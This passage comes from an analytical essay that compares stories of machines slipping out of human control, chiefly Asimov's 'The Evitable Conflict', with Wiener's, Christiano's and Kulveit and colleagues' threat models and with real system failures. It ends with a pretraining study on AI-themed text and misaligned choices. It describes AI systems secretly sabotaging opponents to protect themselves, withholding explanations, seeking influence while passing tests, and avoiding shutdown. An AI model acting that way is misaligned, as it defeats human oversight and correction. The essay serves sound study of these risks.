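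| Part of the Mexican canal caves in | The engineer, Francisco Villafranca, is a member | He resigns after an offer of a lower post |
| Output falls at the Almaden mercury mine | At least one of the people involved at its owner is a member | The owner is selling the mine to a Spanish group |
| World Steel produces too much | Five directors are members | Calvin expects them to lose control of the industry |

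Byerley wants to outlaw the Society. Calvin tells him that disobedience can't be the cause, because the Machines record it and allow for it. Suppose the best output is 100 tons of steel, and a director always produces 10% more than the Machine recommends. The Machine can recommend 91 tons, and the director will produce 100. If the Machines can compensate in this way, the remaining failures must be intentional.

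Calvin thinks the Machines have extended the First Law to forbid harm to humanity, because they work for everyone. This lets them harm an individual slightly to prevent greater harm to others. Economic disruption harms humanity, and its most likely cause is the destruction of the Machines, so they must protect themselves first. Without being told to do so or to value their own survival, they arrange small failures that push their opponents out of important jobs. Omohundro later concluded that systems with almost any goal would have reason to protect themselves.

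The same law leads to secrecy. When Byerley gave a Machine the facts about the steel surplus and asked for an explanation, it answered, "The matter admits of no explanation." Calvin thinks an explanation exists but would hurt people's pride and make them unhappy, which the law forbids the Machines to do. She adds that people don't know what would be best for humanity in the end. It might be a farming society with fewer people, or even a rigid caste system, and the Machines would move towards it without telling anyone. They could hamper any attempt to stop them because they control the economy.

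### Whether Asimov's ending is hopeful

Byerley responds to this with "How horrible!", and Calvin answers, "Perhaps how wonderful!" Some readers side with Calvin. Asimov Reviews summarises her conclusion as a more wonderful future than humanity could manage alone, and COVE's *Isaac Asimov, "The Evitable Conflict"* calls the Machines' world idyllic. Deseret News (2026), which rereads the story in light of current AI, is more suspicious, saying that the Machines never making mistakes is "the idea, anyway" and describing them as starting to glitch.

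The hopeful reading makes more sense given the story's concern with atomic war. Byerley recalls centuries of dynastic, religious and colonial wars that people considered inevitable, followed by ideological conflicts fought with atomic weapons. The title means that such conflicts can now be avoided. Someone who expected atomic war in 1950 might have accepted losing control of the economy to prevent it.

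It also depends on Calvin being right, and she admits that she is guessing. The best evidence for her theory is Villafranca's claim that the Machine gave him a different answer before the cave-in, but he had a strong motive to blame the Machine. Byerley looked for Society members after he found the failures, and he doesn't say how many non-members suffered similar setbacks. Calvin never explains how the layoffs at Tientsin would help remove the Society's members.

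The official in charge of the Eastern Region gives a more ordinary explanation, that mistakes increase as the economy becomes more complicated. The region's yeast industry has grown twentyfold under the Machine, while the proportion wasted has risen up to a hundredfold. Byerley would see much the same figures if the Machines were getting worse. Calvin's theory can attribute any good result to the Machines' competence and any bad one to a hidden plan, so no economic statistic could count against it.

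She isn't an impartial judge either. In the previous story in the collection, she says she likes robots considerably better than human beings and that one would make the best possible civil executive. She also believes Byerley is a robot, although he had his body destroyed so that nobody could prove it. If she is right, the only official who investigates the Machines is bound by the same First Law as they are.

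## What stories and technical accounts each capture

Researchers have also described societies losing control of their machines, and some have borrowed from fiction. In the three accounts below, the optimising system grows from a single learning machine to companies, police forces and finally whole economies. Unlike stories, these accounts give reasons that a critic can check.

### Wiener: a purpose nobody can correct in time

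The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argues against the belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it and so must always stay under their control. His counterexample is a checkers program that adjusted its strategy using records of past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

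As machines learn, their designers understand less about how they reach decisions. The designers might work it out eventually, but the machine may have finished its task by then. People therefore need to be able to stop the machine and to know in time that they should. Wiener compares this to ataxia, a condition in which patients with working muscles fall over because they can't sense the position of their limbs.

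Wiener illustrates the danger of giving a machine the wrong purpose with the sorcerer's apprentice, who makes a broom carry water and nearly drowns before his master returns. A bottle factory programmed for maximum production could similarly bankrupt its owner, who might not realise until he had a huge stock of unsold bottles that it should have stopped six months earlier. When people can't interfere quickly, Wiener concludes, they had better be sure that the machine's purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". He is especially worried about nuclear war. A machine could learn to fight one only from war games, and if the rules for winning the game were wrong, it might win by those rules while destroying its own country.

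Arthur Samuel, who wrote IBM's checkers program, published a refutation in *Science* later that year. He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have come from its programmer or follow from the programmer's rules. This is a good reply to the claim that the checkers program wanted to win, but it doesn't address the bottle factory example, in which the owner goes bankrupt because the machine followed its program.

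### Christiano: goals that are easy to measure

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote *What failure looks like* (2019) to replace the stereotype of a malicious AI that suddenly overpowers everyone. The first half is about measurement. A campaign can test many messages to see which ones persuade Bob to vote for Alice. Trial and error works much less well for helping Bob work out whether Alice would make the country better, because success is much harder to measure.

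Machine learning widens this gap because it can try enormous numbers of strategies. Companies then raise profits by manipulating customers, and police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them. For a while people notice and repair the measures, but eventually the repairs become too complicated and people hand that job to systems that also pursue something measurable. There may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because people do get richer for a time and a country that slows down falls behind its rivals.

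The second half is about programs that seek influence. Training keeps whatever scores well, and a program that sought influence would score well because good results would earn it more responsibility. A test for good behaviour would reward it for seeming well behaved. Such programs would remain useful until society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack could then start a cascade of failures, and the programs would stop cooperating. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce such programs. He notes that training changes programs in small steps, so they might acquire roughly the right goals before they are sophisticated enough to scheme.

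The economist Robin Hanson objected in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that economists have long studied what happens when people hire someone to act for them. A hired expert whose work is hard to check can keep an extra gain, called an agency rent. Hanson expects rents to grow roughly in line with the value of the work, so an employer who gets twice as much also loses about twice as much and still comes out ahead. Losses are only modest even in economic models, which typically assume the expert is perfectly rational. He suspects, for example, a twelve-year-old monarch would do better with smarter advisers.

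Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, raised the objection with Christiano, who doesn't think his scenario requires unusually high rents. In his view, the main loss comes later, once AI systems have accumulated enough from ordinary rents to have more influence over the future than people do.

An example with invented figures shows how this could happen. Suppose people own everything at first and earn 5% a year on it, but their AI advisers keep two percentage points of that return and reinvest all they keep, also at 5%. People's wealth then grows by 3% a year and total wealth by 5%. After 36 years people are almost three times as rich but own only half of everything, and after a century they own about 15%. Hanson could therefore be right that people gain every year even if Christiano is right about who ends up in charge.

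The example assumes that AI systems can own wealth and that their rents don't shrink. Carlier and Davidson point out that AI systems are easy to copy, so competition between them could keep rents low. They also found only two papers in which the employer is less rational than the expert, so the existing research is weak evidence for either side.

### Kulveit and colleagues: institutions that no longer need people

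The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), doesn't require any machine to seek power. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on people. About 60% of US GDP goes to labour and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, so most companies have to hire people and sell to them. States need taxpayers, soldiers and citizens who mostly obey the law without being forced to.

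If AI does people's work better and more cheaply, institutions stop depending on people, and people's deliberate efforts to steer those institutions get weaker too. A strike achieves little if the employer can replace the strikers. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to voters. Competition discourages companies from limiting their use of AI, because a company that insists on close human oversight may be slower than its rivals. When people lose influence in one area, they then lose it in others, as when companies spend their profits on lobbying for rules that increase those profits.

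In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but have little say in what the economy is for. In the severe one, people struggle to afford necessities because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues think that this could lead to human extinction and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that this is technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course and society adapts. He objects that, in this account, feedback loops only make things worse and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop it. They answer that people would have to use politics and culture to defend their economic power while companies were using money to influence both. This is a reason opposition might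 fail, but it doesn't establish that it would.

Other critics question whether the outcome would be bad. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people are selfish and often incompetent, so handing decisions to AI that reliably serves them could be an improvement. It rates the danger as about ten times less likely than a catastrophe from extreme concentration of power or from misaligned AI. In a comment on Kulveit's forum post about the paper, Matthew Barnett compares humanity to the aristocracy, whose loss of influence in the industrial revolution is not generally considered bad. The comparison fits the milder outcome better than the one in which people can't afford necessities.

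One of the paper's authors, answering a related objection in the discussion of *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, said that problems requiring cooperation might remain even if everyone had a perfectly loyal AI representative. For example, several local governments in an arms race could each have an excellent AI diplomat and still fail to agree on a treaty. The author isn't certain, and says it depends on whether cooperation gets easier or harder as everyone gets smarter.

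### The accounts beside the stories

The stories in the table are "The Machine Stops", "Autofac", *BLAME!*, *Colossus* and "The Evitable Conflict".

| | Stories | Wiener | Christiano | Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One machine or many systems | Usually one system, sometimes with many parts | One machine at a time | Many | Many, including companies and states |
| Whether it has intentions | Clearly in *Colossus*, possibly in "The Evitable Conflict" | Not needed | Not at first, later a wish for influence | Not needed |
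| How visible the failure is | Obvious in the end, except in "The Evitable Conflict" | Hidden until the damage is done | Disputed, then obvious | Masked by economic growth |
| How fast it comes | From days in *Colossus* to generations in "The Machine Stops" | Faster than people can react | Slowly, then possibly all at once | Slowly |
| What prevents stopping it | Dependence, an impossible condition, a lost credential, a sealed design or secrecy | Too little information in time | Other automated systems, and programs that pass every test | Competition, and people's loss of bargaining power |
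| Who bears the harm | Usually nearly everyone | The owner, or a whole country | Most people | Humanity |

Stories and technical accounts differ most clearly in the number of systems involved. The usual contrast between malicious machines in fiction and indifferent ones in technical work is too simple, because Colossus is the only machine in the table that openly demands obedience. A story can follow one Machine more easily than a thousand companies, but the relays that could disconnect a plant in Spain in 2025 belonged to many owners.

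### How they compare with the real cases

All three technical accounts predict wrong proxies, and so does "Autofac", so a case with a wrong proxy is weak evidence for any one of them. They differ more on why the wrong proxy stays in use. Wiener urges people to be sure of the purpose before they start the machine. New York's fire researchers already knew that response time was a proxy, and a patient group had told the developers of the UK liver score what its five-year limit would do. In both cases the data for a better measure were missing, which fits Christiano's point that institutions pursue what they can measure over short periods.

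The feedback loop in "Autofac" best matches the one in predictive policing. Christiano's example is a weaker match because his police forces hide crimes to improve their figures, while predictive policing can mislead a department even when its records are honest. Kulveit and colleagues come closer than Christiano when they describe AI-generated text and images ending up in the training data of later models.

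Six years before the Iberian blackout, Christiano described a cascade in which sophisticated programs take advantage of the chaos. The Spanish relays were far simpler, so a cascade can happen with much less intelligence than he described. Wiener's account fits the control room better. Much like his patient with ataxia, the operators could have acted, by switching on more reactors, but didn't know in time that they should.

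Forster's "The Machine Stops" comes closest to depicting an institution that won't stop. In the story, complaints about a committee have to go through that committee. Australia's Ombudsman was in a similar position when it investigated Robodebt, because it depended on the departments under investigation for documents about the scheme.

Robodebt is a difficult case for Kulveit and colleagues' account, because people ran it in a democracy that still depended on its citizens' work and taxes. A state's need for people seems to protect them less than the account suggests. But the scheme pursued current and former welfare recipients, and a government may worry less about losing their cooperation than that of richer taxpayers, which would roughly fit the account. Two of the recipients helped end the scheme by suing, the sort of opposition Jedlička finds missing from the account.

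Neither the stories nor the technical accounts cover appeals, budgets or contractors in much depth. Nobody in the five stories has to find savings before a budget deadline. Christiano mentions suppressed complaints, but not a tribunal that cancels one person's debt and leaves the other debts in place. Hanson's economics is more useful because he notes that hired experts are harder to manage when their actions are hidden and their results are hard to judge. Both are true of a Medicare contractor that wrongly refuses an injection to a patient who never appeals.

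The technical accounts also mostly treat humanity as one group that wins or loses together. In the real cases, the systems harmed particular people, such as residents of the Bronx, younger liver patients and drug users in West Oakland, while others gained or noticed nothing. *BLAME!* captures this unevenness somewhat better, since its machines recognise only people with the right gene.

Fiction did best on dependence and lost skills, which Forster described in 1909. Kulveit and colleagues give an economic reason for the loss: once people expect a job to be automated, they stop paying to train for it, which makes automation more necessary. In Forster's story, the people who are left get used to the faults, so they notice the lost skills too late. Spain had a milder version of this problem in 2025, when restarting the grid depended on a process that, according to the regulator, had never been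 fully tested.

This comparison makes both the stories and the technical accounts look more accurate than they are. Thousands of stories feature machines, and someone who already knows about Robodebt and the blackout can pick the few that fit. The technical accounts are broad enough that some part of each was likely to match something. Christiano himself writes that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be very unlikely.

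### What stories do to people's expectations

According to the Royal Society's 2018 report *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, popular portrayals of AI in the English-speaking West tend to be either too hopeful or too frightening and to focus on humanlike robots, which could distort public debate. The fire, liver and welfare systems had no bodies, so someone watching for robots would have missed them.

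Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study how cultures imagine AI, examined about 300 works of fiction and non-fiction for a 2019 article. They found four common hopes, each paired with a fear:

- a much longer life, and the loss of one's humanity
- freedom from work, and becoming useless
- having every desire met, and no longer needing other people
- power over others, and machines that rebel

"The Machine Stops" combines the second and third pairs of hopes and fears. Cave, Dihal and Kate Coughlan presented all of these hopes and fears to the British public in a survey, as eight scenarios. Only two, an easier life and a longer one, caused more excitement than concern. A quarter of respondents thought AI meant robots, and many felt they had no control over its development. The survey can't show that stories caused these views, since people also read the news and worry about their jobs.

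Expectations can still change what happens. Jedlička gives the example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause major social conflict before the technology exists. A widely believed story of inevitable decline might provoke people to try to prevent it or convince them that trying is pointless.

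Experts use these images too, as Wiener did with the broom. In his essay, Christiano contrasts the popular picture of an AI takeover with his own alternative, which he presents as a story in two parts.

### What writing about AI does to models

Language models learn from text that includes science fiction, news about AI and research on how AI might go wrong. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney and became moody or hostile. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and this text became part of later training data. According to Kulveit and colleagues, even models from other companies, such as Llama 3.1 405B, easily start behaving the same way after a few lines of prompting.

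In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran what they call the first controlled study of this effect. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter language models on about 550 billion tokens of text. One got ordinary data, and another got the same data with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two got ordinary data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

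The test had 4,174 questions. Each described a situation and offered an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown or secretly making a successor loyal to the model's own goals. For 2,671 of the questions, the synthetic documents covered similar situations. The other 1,503 had no matching documents, so they tested whether any effect carried over to situations the documents didn't cover.

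| Training data | Misaligned choices, matching documents | Misaligned choices, no matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI therefore made these models choose worse on average. Ignorance alone is unlikely to explain the filtered model's better result, because random guessing would have given 50%. The extra documents about bad behaviour had a small effect, and none on the questions without matching documents. Examples of good behaviour had a much larger effect, which extended to those questions too.

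Companies train a model further to make it helpful and safe before releasing it. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same additional training and then instructed them to be helpful, harmless and honest. The ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. Unexpectedly, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI now did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make such behaviour easier to correct in later training. The good examples worked nearly as well when they were included only in the last 1% of basic training. They lowered average scores on ability tests by two to four percentage points.

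Choosing between two written answers is very different from running a server for a week. The models were far smaller than the leading ones, and training was too expensive to repeat with different random starting points, so some of the differences could be due to chance. The additional training was also simpler than what the leading companies use. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote all the questions based on writing about AI safety, so even the questions without matching documents may have resembled the synthetic documents.

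The filter removed fiction, journalism and technical papers together, and the synthetic documents also mixed these forms, so the experiment doesn't show that novels are to blame. To test hopeful fiction, Tice and colleagues had 5,219 out-of-copyright stories rewritten to include a good AI, such as a steadfast companion for Huckleberry Finn, and made another 28,872 stories about a virtuous character. Both sets worked much less well than the plain documents. But much of their text was plot and scenery, and they resembled the test questions less than the documents did, so it isn't clear whether fiction itself was the problem.

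This result partly supports the suspicion, raised by the blackmail tests of 2025, that models imitate the dangerous machines described in their training data. If it holds for larger models, adding plain descriptions of AI systems that accept being switched off would help developers more than removing *Colossus* from the data.
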